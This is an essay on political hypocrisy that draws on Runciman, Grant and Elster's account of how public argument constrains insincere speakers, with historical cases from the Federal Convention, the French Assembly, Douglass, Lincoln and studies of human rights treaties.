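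Actual dictatorships have usually been full of hypocrites. Behavioral Scientist's *George Orwell's Surprising Stance on Hypocrisy* describes the Soviet elite of the 1930s, who claimed to serve the working class but had servants and second homes while millions starved. Their children graded people by the make of their cars. Orwell had this kind of regime in mind in *Animal Farm* (1945), where the pigs discover whisky and add the words "to excess" to the commandment "No animal shall drink alcohol".

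Every society makes exceptions to its rules, and Times Higher Education's *Political Hypocrisy* (2008) concludes from Runciman's book that such exceptions do not make a liberal order equivalent to a tyranny. The pigs in Orwell's *Animal Farm*, by contrast, make theirs in secret. They alter the commandments on the barn wall, and the other animals think they misremembered them. In a country with a free press, somebody keeps a record of the original rules.

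### Hillary Clinton's mask

Runciman applied his distinction to Hillary Clinton, who was running for the Democratic nomination when he was finishing the book. Her husband Bill, he wrote, had "limitless faith in his own goodness of heart", whereas she had built a public persona to please voters and advance her career, and was unlikely to forget that she had done so. Runciman thought that politicians who have to combine ambition with pandering are less likely than those who believe they are sincere to deceive themselves about their own characters, or at least about the nature of political hypocrisy.

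The Conservative politician John Redwood, in *John Redwood reviews “Political Hypocrisy” by David Runciman*, reports that the book sorts other leaders in the same way, with Bill Clinton and Tony Blair as sincere but untruthful, and Gordon Brown and Al Gore as honest but hypocritical. "Honest hypocrite" sounds like a contradiction. In the London Review of Books' *Liars Hypocrites and Crybabies*, Runciman explains that some hypocrites lie about what they believe, while others conceal the truth about themselves by sticking to the truth in public. Someone who answers every question accurately and gives nothing away tells no lies, but she is still wearing a mask. (This is a different person from the honest hypocrite in Jordan and colleagues' experiments, who openly admits his lapses.)

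Willetts thought that Runciman ranked hypocrites in the wrong order when it came to political "narratives", the stories that make separate policies look like one plan. Blair could make unconnected measures sound like a scheme to transform Britain. Brown set out deliberately to build such stories, and according to Willetts he chose policies such as identity cards and 42-day detention because they drew a dividing line against the Conservatives. In Willetts's view, the knowing hypocrite did more harm than the self-deceived one in this case, because he bent policies to fit the story. Willetts preferred politicians who come upon their story while trying to solve a real problem. This is a fair objection to calculation, but it does little to defend the self-deceived, because a politician who finds his story in his work and tells it truthfully is hardly a hypocrite at all.

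### People who need each other without being friends

The American political theorist Ruth Grant had already argued in *Hypocrisy and Integrity* (1997) that political hypocrisy is unavoidable, more because of politicians' relations to one another than because of their characters. Friends who want the same things can be frank, enemies can fight, and strangers can ignore each other. Politicians, however, depend on the voluntary help of people whose interests conflict with their own. They can neither force these people to cooperate nor count on their affection, so they flatter them and profess more trust and concern than they feel. Open bargaining cannot always replace this flattery, because people want respect as well as good terms, and an ally who learns that he is merely useful may take his votes elsewhere.

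Times Higher Education mentions a case from Runciman's book that fits Grant's argument well. In 2007 Martin McGuinness, a former commander in the Irish Republican Army, entered government in Northern Ireland beside Ian Paisley, the Protestant preacher who had spent decades denouncing any compromise with Irish nationalists. The two men were soon smiling together in public, and at first some of this must have been a show. If either had insisted on saying publicly everything he thought of the other, the government would probably have soon collapsed.

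Grant argued that a person of integrity can compromise and even dissemble while keeping principles that limit what he will do. She drew on Molière's plays, in which Tartuffe is a fraud who preys on a pious household and Alceste is so devoted to frankness that he ends by planning to leave human society. Tillyris (2015), in *The Virtue of Vice*, agrees that politicians live amid conflict and dependence, but he thinks Grant understates the conflict by treating it as one of interests. He argues that politicians also hold incompatible ideas of what a good life is, and that no bargain can remove that conflict. He calls hypocrisy the glue of a virtuous political life, but he does not excuse politicians who deny that they have abused public funds.

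Runciman asks whether a politician understands that she is wearing a mask, while Grant asks whether cooperation requires the mask and whether any principle limits its use. Voters can more easily investigate Grant's questions, because votes, deals and broken promises leave a record.

### How a voter could tell

Runciman's own question is hard to answer from outside, because voters cannot observe whether a politician believes her own speeches. But they can hear what politicians claim about themselves, and some of those claims should put them on guard. A candidate may say that he is not really a politician, or that he alone is sincere and his rivals are frauds. He may also say that he agonised for a long time in private over a decision he took for party advantage, a claim Runciman particularly disliked. Such claims conceal the part that performance plays in politics, whether or not the speaker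 has fooled himself. Voters can therefore detect second-order hypocrisy when it takes the form of a public denial that politics involves performance.

Even this is a rough guide. An admission of hypocrisy can be a way to deceive. Tillyris recalls the scene in which Tartuffe, accused of being a scoundrel, replies truthfully that he is wicked and worthless. His host Orgon takes this for humility and tries to give Tartuffe his fortune. Voters' feelings also affect whom they judge to be hypocrites. Runciman remarks that Hobbes claimed to loathe Presbyterians because they were hypocrites, but may just as well have thought them hypocrites because he loathed them. And a politician who admits to wearing a mask may suffer for it, as Clinton did in the 2016 campaign.

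The distinction may also excuse too much. Redwood complained that Runciman's definition of hypocrisy is almost as broad as lying in general, and the reviewer in Times Higher Education wanted more systematic grounds for deciding which departures from the truth are acceptable. For example, a leader might take a country to war on weak evidence. If he knows the evidence is weak and overstates it, he knows he is wearing a mask. If he has talked himself into believing it, he is a second-order hypocrite. The soldiers he sends are in the same danger either way, and it would be strange to think much better of him in the first case.

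Runciman gives a better test for this case at the end of his main text. He thought many political hypocrisies are unavoidable and some deserve encouragement, but he took from Hobbes the warning that hypocrisy can "ruin everything for everyone" when it stops people from seeing what is at stake in their political life. Both versions of the war leader fail that test. The test also fits Dennis Thompson's objection to Shklar, that citizens need true information to hold anyone to account. The Nation's criticism still applies, because people usually discover only afterwards how much damage a deception did.

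### Politicians who drop the pretence

Runciman's afterword to the 2018 edition, quoted at length in *Trump, hypocrisy and lies* (2020), is about Donald Trump. Runciman saw the 2016 presidential election as a contest between an honest hypocrite, Hillary Clinton, and a sincere liar, Trump, who won. Clinton's reserve and mastery of detail had served her well as secretary of state, because diplomats are supposed to hold things back. In 2015 she spent eight hours answering a congressional committee's questions about the deadly attack on the American mission in Benghazi, and came across as smarter than her critics. On the campaign trail, the same precision looked like nit-picking meant to hide what she had done.

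Runciman argued that many people find lying less offensive than hypocrisy because hypocrites seem to look down on them, as if the grown-ups discuss the real business elsewhere and voters need only soothing words. Trump lied constantly and did not try to hide his indifference to the truth, so people felt they could see what they were getting.

Vox Populi (2022) uses the tribute claim to complain that such politicians no longer see any need for a cloak of hypocrisy. Runciman, by contrast, thought Trump was still a hypocrite, and of the worst kind. Trump had lied about who he was by posing as a successful businessman and a friend of the poor, but Runciman thought these lies were part of what made him the chancer he appeared to be. Trump's destructive hypocrisy, in his view, was to pretend that democracy consists of bombast and bullying, when it consists of building coalitions, holding them together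 and passing laws. Runciman called this hypocrisy about democracy, as opposed to the ordinary hypocrisy that democracy cannot do without, and he expected that governing this way would risk getting nothing done. That prediction was too strong, since Trump had signed a large tax cut in December 2017 and, although he lost in 2020, voters returned him to office four years later.

The evidence that voters prefer a liar to a hypocrite is thin. History News Network's *Are Clinton and Trump the Biggest Liars Ever to Run for President?* cites a July 2016 poll in which fewer than a third of respondents called Clinton honest and trustworthy, and Trump scored about the same. Clinton also received nearly three million more votes than Trump, who won through the Electoral College. *Trump, hypocrisy and lies* reasonably cautions that Runciman's analysis looks, on the surface, rather like American pundits'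 habit of reviewing campaigns as theatre.

In "The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue" (2018), the sociologists Oliver Hahl, Minjae Kim and Ezra Zuckerman Sivan tested a more precise account of how voters can regard a candidate as authentic while knowing that he is lying. Their account begins with the "common-knowledge lie", a statement that speaker and audience both know to be false. Telling such a lie openly breaks the rule against lying. To voters who think that the people who uphold such rules are running an unjust system, this can look like proof that the candidate is on their side.

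Hahl, Kim and Sivan asked participants in two online experiments to judge candidates in an invented college election. The lying candidate seemed more authentic to participants on his side, but only when the scenario gave them reason to think that the system was treating their group illegitimately. In their survey after the 2016 election, many Trump voters saw his claim that the Chinese had invented global warming as a protest against the elite rather than as literally true.

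The results support part of Runciman's afterword. They fit his remark that there was something transparent about Trump's evasions, and explain why a lie that nobody believes can win more trust than a careful half-truth. But the candidate's appeal depended on a grievance, and Runciman writes as though the hypocrite's tone of superiority were enough to produce it. The experiments also did not measure whether voters mind a hypocrite more than a liar. And the candidate's appeal depended on the rule against lying still being in force, since his supporters would have learned nothing about him from seeing him break a rule that nobody upheld.

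## How public argument binds insincere speakers

Trump dropped the pretence of principle and did well with some voters, but most politicians keep it up. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster thinks that it costs them something, and that other people benefit. He distinguishes two ways of reaching agreement. People can argue, which means giving reasons that are supposed to hold for everyone, or they can bargain, which means exchanging threats and promises. A selfish speaker might seem to need only bargaining, yet selfish speakers argue all the time. Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French translation of his 1995 essay "Strategic Uses of Argument", explains why they do so and what follows. He calls the result the civilizing force of hypocrisy, and it comes about in three steps:

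1. A speaker wants something for himself or his group. He cannot give that as his reason in front of an audience, so he looks for a principle that supports the same proposal.
2. If the principle fits his interest exactly, listeners will not believe that he holds it. He therefore chooses one that gives him less than he wanted. In later work, Elster named this limit the imperfection constraint.
3. Once he has defended a principle in public, he looks like an opportunist if he drops it when it goes against him. Elster called this the consistency constraint.

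Public argument can leave a speaker as selfish as he was before. Elster claims that it still produces fairer decisions on average than bargaining would, because powerful people cannot use all their power and have to make proposals that offer something to the weak.

### Why a selfish speaker gives reasons

Elster gives several reasons why self-interested speakers appeal to principle. An assembly usually has some members with no stake in a dispute, and a good principle may win their votes even if they know the speaker is acting from self-interest. A speaker with little power can also gain by seeming to act on principle, because opponents expect him to refuse a compromise and may give way. Principles can hide a private deal from the people it would hurt, or let the losing side give in without humiliation. Some assemblies also punish members who openly argue for their own interests.

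All these explanations assume that some people care about the public good. Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* gives the example of Václav Havel, whose circle wrote the electoral law for Czechoslovakia's first free parliament after the fall of communism. Majority voting would have let their movement, Civic Forum, sweep the elections, and Havel also liked it because citizens could vote for individuals. They chose proportional representation instead so that every political tendency, including the Communists, would have seats. Self-interested politicians can borrow the language of impartiality only because people like this exist.

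Elster suspects that a few sincere people may be enough, since others will imitate them out of self-interest when nobody knows who is sincere, but he admits this is speculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) connects the idea with John Stuart Mill, who thought an honest minority could sometimes restrain a majority of knaves. On this view, public debate can help even if the public is no wiser than its representatives, because it adds the honest people in the audience to those already in the chamber.

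### An invented example

Suppose a county council has a road fund of £120,000 for three villages. Half of the villagers live in Northam, and its spokesman wants as much of the money as he can get. The councillors who decide have no stake in the matter, and Northam gets nothing if they reject his proposal. He considers three rules. All the figures are invented, including the chances of success.

| Rule | Northam's share | Defence in public | Chance of success | Average gain |
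|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only villages with a harbour get money | £120,000 | Harbours help everyone's trade, but only Northam has one | 10% | £12,000 |
| Shares follow population | £60,000 | Every resident counts equally | 80% | £48,000 |
| Villages get equal shares | £40,000 | Every village counts equally | 90% | £36,000 |

The spokesman does best by arguing for division by population, which gives him half of what he wanted. Equal shares would be easier to defend but would give away more than he has to. Suppose instead that the villages had settled the matter privately, and that Northam, which owns the only quarry, had refused to sell stone unless it received £90,000. The other villages would have shared £30,000. With public argument they get £60,000, although the spokesman cares no more about them than he would have in private.

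This result depends on the councillors being sceptical. If the harbour rule had more than a 40 per cent chance of success, its average gain would be above £48,000 and the spokesman would ask for everything.

The following year the council needs to raise money from the same villages, and somebody reminds the spokesman of his principle. If payments follow population, Northam pays half of the levy instead of the third it would pay under equal shares. On a levy of £60,000 it pays £10,000 more, which is half of the extra £20,000 it gained when he argued for population. On a levy above £120,000 it would lose more than it had gained. A spokesman who cannot predict next year's business therefore has a selfish reason to choose a rule he could accept whether Northam was paying or receiving.

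### Principles that fit too well

Elster illustrates the imperfection constraint with taxes. Rich people who want a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else can say that the benefits will eventually reach the poor, but listeners will notice how well this argument suits the people making it. The rich would do better to propose a cut for some of the rich and some of the poor.

Elster's historical example is the Federal Convention of 1787, which wrote the American constitution. James Madison argued there that strict property qualifications for senators would protect the people from themselves, rather than the rich from the people. Elster finds such arguments suspect because they match the interests of property owners so closely. A literacy requirement is easier to defend, since literacy is only roughly correlated with property. Property owners who propose it lose a few allies and let in a few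 opponents, which makes them more believable. But Elster elsewhere describes Madison as disinterested, so the constraint may also count against a sincere speaker whose principle suits the rich.

A speaker can sometimes satisfy the constraint while giving up very little. Elster notes that Americans at various times used literacy as a pretext for keeping black people and Catholics out of politics. In the 1920s, Yale wanted to admit fewer Jewish students without open quotas, which had recently caused a scandal at Harvard. It adopted a policy of geographical diversity instead, which reduced admissions from the New York area, where many Jews lived. Because the policy could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee and hurt a Protestant from Hoboken, Yale could deny that it was discriminating by religion. Yale lost a few Protestant students through this hypocrisy, which did little for the Jewish applicants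 it turned away.

In another dispute at the Convention, the constraint seems to have had little effect. The small states wanted equal representation in the Senate, and the large states wanted representation by population. John Dickinson of Delaware called it unfair to leave any state without a senator, while Madison, from populous Virginia, called any departure from proportional representation unjust. Both principles fitted their speakers' interests exactly, but neither side had to give up its principle for that reason. Audiences may tolerate a perfect fit when many people accept the principle on its own merits. *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates* notes in its summary of Elster that speakers also have a wide choice of principles, since they can appeal to either overall efficiency or individual rights.

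### Keeping to a principle in public

Madison gave the consistency constraint as a reason to keep the public out of the Constitutional Convention. The delegates met behind closed doors and agreed to keep their discussions secret. He later explained that if they had committed themselves publicly at first, they would have thought consistency required them to stand their ground, whereas in private nobody felt obliged to keep an opinion he had stopped believing. Public commitment can therefore hold honest speakers to their mistakes as well as selfish speakers to fair principles.

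Standing on principle can lose a speaker a favourable compromise, as happened in the French Constituent Assembly, which wrote France's first constitution between 1789 and 1791. Jean-Joseph Mounier, the leader of the moderates, wanted a parliament with two chambers and an absolute royal veto. In August 1789, three radicals privately offered him both, provided that the king gave up his right to dissolve the assembly, the upper chamber could only delay laws, and regular conventions were held to revise the constitution. Mounier refused, saying that it would be wrong to make concessions on a matter of principle, though some historians think he simply believed he had the votes. In September, the Assembly rejected a second chamber and gave the king only a delaying veto. Mounier may have been sincere, so he illustrates the rigidity that Madison feared rather than the pressure on a hypocrite.

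Elster points out that speakers need to be consistent to deceive people about their motives, but not to persuade them. Listeners who know that a speaker is out for himself can still find his argument good. The spokesman for Northam could argue for population-based payments one year and equal payments the next if the councillors regarded him as his village's advocate, just as clients expect a barrister to argue either side. The consistency constraint therefore binds the hypocrite, who wants listeners to think he believes in his principle, more tightly than the open partisan.

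A speaker who keeps repeating a principle may come to believe it, as people in the essay-writing experiments moved towards the view they had defended. But Elster's constraints can work even if the speaker's beliefs don't change. Governments that sign treaties similarly give their critics something to quote, though usually over a much longer period.

### Lobbyists in public and in private

If Elster is right, people should appeal to their own interests less often in public. The Swedish political scientist Daniel Naurin tested this in *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007) by comparing industry lobbyists' public and confidential letters to officials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his earlier work on the European Union, lobbyists argued in terms of the common good even in private, and they appealed to self-interest more in public.

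The sociologist Nina Eliasoph observed that American activists talked about justice and the common good among themselves, but appealed more to their own interests in public. Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer found public-spirited discussion in European Union committees that most citizens have never heard of.

A likely explanation is that the official who reads a lobbyist's private letter cannot defend a decision by saying that it will please a company, so the lobbyist has to supply reasons the official can use. If the letter is public, the lobbyist's own members may read it too, and they are paying him to fight for them. In the invented example, the spokesman might ask for the whole £120,000 if half of Northam came to the meeting to cheer him on.

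Naurin's result is a serious problem for the claim that publicity makes speakers less openly selfish. It is less of a problem for the claim that selfish people make better proposals when they have to persuade somebody impartial, because the lobbyists had to do that even in private. Lobbyists are also unusual, since everyone knows whose interests they represent. Elster expected the rule against selfish argument to be stronger when people write constitutions than in ordinary politics. Naurin studied what lobbyists wrote, so the result does not show whether public argument leads to fairer decisions.

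A later laboratory experiment by Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes, published in 2018, measured the accuracy of committee decisions, not their fairness. Committee members had a reason to look competent. When outsiders could observe each member's contributions, committees shared information less well and made more mistakes than those that met in secret. The experiment did not test whether people justify selfish demands differently in public, so it bears more on the drawbacks of an audience than on Elster's mechanism.

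### What an audience can do to a debate

People thinking aloud try out ideas, hesitate and drop bad arguments, which can look like weakness to an audience. Speakers in public may therefore read out prepared positions instead of responding to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ellen Meade and David Stasavage's work on central banks, which found that experts concerned about their careers were less willing to dissent when the public would learn what they had said. The political theorist Simone Chambers accepts that an audience pushes speakers towards reasons that refer to the public interest, but warns that these may be shallow or manipulative and chosen to please a crowd.

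The French Assembly met in public, and spectators constantly interrupted its debates. Mounier wanted committees to do much of the work, so that members could reason calmly without worrying about their vanity or public disapproval. The deputy Bouche objected that committees would weaken revolutionary fervour, and the Assembly soon met only in full session. Deputies competed to be the most radical, and parties became stuck with positions they had first taken for tactical reasons.

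The radicals also insisted on roll-call votes, which let spectators see who opposed them and circulate lists of names around Paris. Elster concludes that many deputies spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear, and he thinks this fear had much to do with the defeat of the second chamber and the absolute veto. These deputies were hypocrites in the strict sense. An audience makes insincere speakers conform to whatever standard it enforces, and here that standard was what the Paris crowd wanted, which was not necessarily fair.

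Secrecy also did harm at the Philadelphia convention. Elster thinks the quality of argument there was often very high, but some of the bargaining was brutal, above all over slavery. Southern delegates hardly tried to show that slavery was right, although Charles Pinckney said that the example of the whole world justified it. Mostly they threatened to leave the Union and warned that their states would not ratify a constitution that harmed slaveholders. Elster suggests that a public debate might have forced them to be less blunt. But they might also have tried to impress slaveholders at home, and they could still have walked out.

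Impartial argument did sometimes win behind those closed doors. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts wanted to limit the number of new western states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic ones. Roger Sherman of Connecticut replied by appealing to family interest, since the delegates' own children and grandchildren were as likely to live in the new states as in the old. George Mason of Virginia had already argued from principle that if western states joined the Union, the others must treat them as equals. Elster counts the outcome as a victory for impartiality, since people who had not yet settled in the west had no delegates to bargain for them. (Virginia, which then included Kentucky, had less to fear from the west than Massachusetts did.)

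### Elster's own doubts

Elster thought that arguing is better than bargaining, whether in public or in private, and that closed doors are better than open ones for both. The best arrangement would then be argument behind closed doors. But delegates who meet in private are tempted to bargain, so the practical choice is usually between bargaining in private and arguing in public. He declined to say which is better in general.

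He also described speakers who disguise threats as warnings, a kind of hypocrisy that he did not expect to civilise anyone. Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the Convention that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. He added that he did not mean to intimidate anybody and was only describing a natural consequence. Gouverneur Morris answered that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would, and went on to mention the gallows. A few days after Bedford's speech, Bedford and a defender of Morris both said that these remarks had only been predictions.

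Presenting threats as warnings kept the debate polite but did not make the outcome fairer. Some people can also do this more easily than others. A union leader can warn that he will not be able to stop his members from striking, while an employer cannot pretend that a lockout is beyond his control. A leader who stirs up his followers to make a warning credible may find that he really cannot control them.

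Elster called even his main claim speculative, and accepted that if the stronger side deserves its advantage, argument may unfairly reduce it. He also knew that treating speakers as purely selfish was a simplification. Alexis de Tocqueville, who sat in the French parliament in the 1840s, thought that party politicians were less often insincere than people supposed, because they could acquire a temporary conviction whenever it served their interests. Such a politician is closer to Runciman's second-order hypocrite than to the calculating speaker in Elster's account.

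Elster recommended that constitution-making committees work in secret and that the full assembly debate in public. Delegates can then change their minds in committee, but must publicly defend any deal they make there. He thought that Philadelphia had too little publicity and the French Assembly too much, and that Spain may have come closer to the right balance in 1978. The Spanish parties kept their committee proceedings secret and agreed to present drafts of single provisions rather than complete rival constitutions. They still traded concessions on a large scale over the Church, the autonomy of the provinces, and economic and social policy.

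## Whether unmet public ideals raise standards over time

Elster's consistency constraint holds a speaker to his words only while his listeners remember them. States, firms and communities also proclaim standards, and critics may go on quoting these for centuries. An unmet public ideal is a standard that a state, firm or community proclaims and does not yet keep. Some defenders of hypocrisy think that such ideals gradually improve conduct, even if the people who proclaimed them had no plans to change anything. The argument has five steps:

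1. An authority proclaims a standard.
2. People see that its conduct falls short.
3. Some of them can complain and get a hearing.
4. The authority would pay a high price for openly giving up the standard.
5. It therefore changes its conduct.

Any of these steps can fail. The authority may word the standard so vaguely that nobody can tell whether it has been met, or it may hide the shortfall. The people it harms may have no vote, no newspaper and no access to the courts. The authority may also lose very little by giving up the standard.

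An authority criticised for falling short of a standard it professes can reform, go on pretending to meet the standard, or renounce it. Reform means spending money or giving up power. Pretending brings embarrassment, which grows as critics become better organised. Renouncing the standard loses the authority the votes, allies or trust it gained by professing it.

| Situation | Cost of reform | Cost of pretending | Cost of renouncing | Cheapest choice |
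|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few critics | 10 | 4 | 15 | Pretend |
| Strong critics, renouncing is costly | 10 | 12 | 15 | Reform |
| Strong critics, renouncing is cheap | 10 | 12 | 7 | Renounce |

The critics campaign equally hard in the last two rows, but they win reform in one and lose the standard they were quoting in the other. Pressure on a hypocrite improves his conduct only if renouncing the standard would hurt him more than living up to it. He can often renounce it with little harm to himself by keeping the words but announcing that they never applied to the people complaining.

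### The Declaration of Independence and slavery

The American Declaration of Independence of 1776 proclaimed that all men are created equal, though its drafter, Thomas Jefferson, and many of its signers owned slaves. Massachusetts, where slaveholding was weak, declared in its constitution of 1780 that all men are born free and equal. Within three years, slaves there had won their freedom by arguing in court that this ruled out slavery. Virginia's Declaration of Rights of 1776 also called all men equally free, but the delegates added a phrase about men entering "into a state of society" so that slaveholders could say that slaves had never entered one. In 1806 Virginia's highest court declined to treat the document as a promise of freedom to slaves. The two states had proclaimed nearly the same ideal, but Virginia's planters had much more to lose by acting on it.

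On 5 July 1852 Frederick Douglass, an abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, gave an Independence Day address in Rochester, New York. Before he spoke, a clergyman read the Declaration of Independence aloud to great applause. Douglass told the audience, "This Fourth July is yours, not mine."

In *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, Douglass says he has nothing left to argue because his opponents have already conceded every point. Virginia punished seventy-two crimes with death if a black man committed them, but only two of them if a white man did. Southern states made it a crime to teach a slave to read. Nobody passes such laws about animals, so slaveholders had admitted that the slave was a responsible human being. Americans had also declared that a man is entitled to liberty. Douglass concludes that the country needs "scorching irony, not convincing argument", and that someone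 must expose its hypocrisy.

Douglass also saw how people use an ideal to hide their failure to live by it. Early in the speech, he cited the English clergyman Sydney Smith's remark that men seldom praise the wisdom of their fathers except to excuse some wickedness of their own. Slave traders boasted of George Washington as their father, though his will provided for his own slaves to be freed. The country honoured liberty where this was easiest. The government called the foreign slave trade piracy and kept a naval squadron off Africa to stop it, while Americans who sold slaves from one state to another passed as respectable businessmen.

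Yet Douglass did not want Americans to drop the ideal. He called the Declaration's principles "saving principles" and ended by drawing hope from them. He also disagreed with abolitionists who considered the Constitution a pro-slavery document, and pointed out that the word "slave" does not appear in it. He asked what people would think of a deed meant to give Rochester a tract of land but never mentioning land. The framers had written "Person held to Service or Labour" instead, and James Madison had told the Convention that it would be wrong to admit in the Constitution that there could be property in men. The framers protected slavery but were embarrassed to name it, and sixty-five years later Douglass used that embarrassment against the slaveholders. Shklar's objection to exposing hypocrisy for its own sake does not apply to Douglass, who exposed it because it protected a cruelty.

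Abraham Lincoln was harsher about American hypocrisy in his letter of 24 August 1855 to Joshua F. Speed, an old friend who owned slaves in Kentucky. Speed admitted that slavery was wrong in the abstract and had written that, as a Christian, he would rejoice if Kansas voted to become a free state. Lincoln replied that all decent slaveholders talked that way but never voted that way, and that no district in a slave state would send a man to Congress who said it in public. Speed's principles did nothing for slaves in Kansas, because none of his neighbours held him to them.

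Lincoln said that the nation had begun by declaring all men equal but now read the declaration as though it added "except negroes". If the Know-Nothings, a party hostile to immigrants, came to power, they would also except foreigners and Catholics, and he would then rather live in Russia, "where despotism can be taken pure, and without the base alloy of hypocracy", as quoted by House Divided, an online archive at Dickinson College. Lincoln was objecting to the exceptions people were adding to the ideal, though the remark sounds like Rousseau's preference for open vice. Two years later he explained why he wanted the ideal kept whole.

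### Lincoln's maxim

Lincoln's speech at Springfield, Illinois, on 26 June 1857, reprinted in the *Collected Works of Abraham Lincoln* (1953), discussed the Supreme Court's decision against Dred Scott, a slave who had sued for his freedom. The court ruled that a black man could not sue in the federal courts and that Congress could not prohibit slavery in the territories. Chief Justice Roger Taney admitted that the language of the Declaration of Independence was broad enough to include the whole human family. But he argued that its framers could not have meant to include black people, since they had not made black people equal to whites at the time. Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois agreed, saying that the signers' character and conduct could be vindicated only by supposing that they had meant the white race alone.

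Douglas and Taney used the signers' failure to practise equality as evidence that they had never proclaimed it. To clear the signers of hypocrisy, Douglas narrowed the ideal to fit their conduct. Anyone who insists that great men always acted on their beliefs can narrow any ideal in the same way. An American willing to call the signers hypocrites, or at least inconsistent, could keep the Declaration's plain meaning.

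Lincoln answered that the signers had not made all white people equal to one another either, so their conduct proved nothing about whom they meant. He said they had no power to confer equality at once. They meant to declare the right so that people could enforce it as circumstances allowed, and to set up a maxim for free society that would be kept in view, "constantly labored for" and approached, though never perfectly attained. He pointed out that the sentence about equality had no practical use in separating from Britain, and inferred that the signers had included it for future use, as an obstacle to later tyrants. He said Douglas's reading made the Declaration mere rubbish after independence, like old wadding left on a battlefield.

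But the same speech contains strong evidence that the maxim was not steadily improving the country. Taney had assumed that white Americans thought better of black people in 1857 than in 1776, and Lincoln showed the reverse. Free black men had been able to vote in five of the thirteen original states, but New Jersey and North Carolina had since taken this right away, New York had greatly restricted it, and Lincoln knew of no new state that had granted it. Masters could once free their slaves as they pleased, but new laws almost prohibited this. State constitutions had begun to forbid legislatures to abolish slavery. The number of slaves grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

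Lincoln himself fell short of the maxim of equality as later Americans understood it. In 1857 he said that black people had the same right as everyone else to eat the bread they earned. But he also said that only separating the races could fully prevent them from mixing, and he hoped to achieve this by resettling black Americans in Africa. If Americans' understanding of equality had stopped there, it would have left out most of what the civil rights movement demanded.

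The slaveholders eventually renounced the ideal. In March 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the new Confederacy, said that Jefferson's generation had been wrong to believe in the equality of races and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. The Emancipation Proclamation came in 1863, eighty-seven years after the Declaration, and slavery ended only after the Confederacy lost a war that killed more than 600,000 people. Britain had abolished slavery in most of its colonies by an act of 1833. It had no comparable declaration, though it had a large religious movement against slavery, and it compensated the slave owners. The American ideal was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for abolition, though it may have hastened it. Many northern voters took the ideal seriously, and Taney and Douglas would hardly have worked so hard to explain it away if it had had no influence.

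At the Lincoln Memorial in 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. called the Constitution and the Declaration of Independence a promissory note to which every American was to fall heir, and said that America had defaulted on it as far as its black citizens were concerned. This image is stricter than Lincoln's. A government can always say that it is still working towards a maxim that nobody perfectly attains, but a promissory note has a creditor and a date on which the debtor must pay.

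Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. By then the critics were much stronger than Douglass had been. Black voters in northern cities could swing elections, television showed the police attacking marchers, and lawyers could appeal to the constitutional amendments passed after the Civil War. Renouncing the ideal had also become damaging. In 1952 the Justice Department had told the Supreme Court, in the school segregation cases, that racial discrimination helped Communist propaganda.

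### Governments that sign human rights treaties

A single country's history cannot show how often unmet ideals lead to reform. Human rights treaties are a better test, because governments sign them on known dates and outside observers report every year on how those governments behave. Governments also risk little by signing, since enforcement is weak.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not, but violations were common. After Hathaway controlled for other influences, such as wealth, war and democracy, ratification was often associated with worse ratings than expected, and no treaty was reliably associated with better ones. Fully democratic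 countries were the exception, as those that had ratified tended to have better ratings. In *Two Cheers for International Law*, written for a general audience, Hathaway reported that torture in countries that had ratified the convention against it was, on average, almost indistinguishable from torture in countries that had not.

Hathaway suggested that treaties might do harm when other countries reward a government for the position it takes rather than for what it does. Ratifying may then relieve the pressure on the government to change and make pretending easier. She did not claim to have proved that treaties make governments behave worse, since governments with bad records may be more inclined to ratify, and observers may learn more about violations in countries that have done so. She added that treaties might still do good in the long run by creating public commitments that activists can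 quote.

*Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* objects that if ratification placed no burden on governments, every country would ratify, and many do not. The objection has some force, but the burden differs between treaties. By 2001, 191 states had joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child and only 124 the Convention against Torture, which suggests that governments do not regard all these promises as equally empty.

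The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton and the sociologist Kiyoteru Tsutsui tested Hathaway's two possibilities together in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), which covered 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They used reports by the American State Department and Amnesty International to score each state every year from 1, for systematic terror against the whole population, to 5, for a secure rule of law. They estimated how the score varied with how many of six major United Nations treaties the state had ratified and with the number of international non-governmental organisations (INGOs) to which its citizens belonged. They allowed for the state's past record, wealth, trade, population and degree of democracy.

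On the model's underlying scale, each extra treaty went with a score lower by 0.069, and each extra INGO with a score higher by about 0.0003. Offsetting one more treaty would therefore take roughly 230 more INGOs, and the average state had links to about 495. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify treaties as window dressing and may go on to repress their people more, but ratification helps make human rights a standard that nobody can openly reject, which activists then use against them. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its violations reached an extreme two years later. In Argentina, by contrast, international pressure contributed to a fall in forced disappearances.

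When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for conditions that affected all states in a particular year, the treaty effect stayed negative but was no longer statistically significant. The positive effect of INGOs survived this check, but some of the influence may run the other way, because people can join these organisations more easily where the government already leaves them alone. The reported models also estimate the effects of treaties and INGOs separately, so they do not test the part of the paradox that matters most to a defender of hypocrisy, which is whether activists achieve more where a government has signed a treaty they can quote.

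In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons argued that treaties work mainly inside countries, by putting reforms on the legislature's agenda, giving lawyers a rule to cite in court, and encouraging people to organise. She found the largest gains in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People there have something to gain from a treaty and some means of getting it, whereas citizens of stable democracies already have most of what it promises and citizens of stable dictatorships are usually too frightened to demand it. Replying to a symposium on the book, Simmons (2010) said that the participants' practical experience far exceeded its findings.

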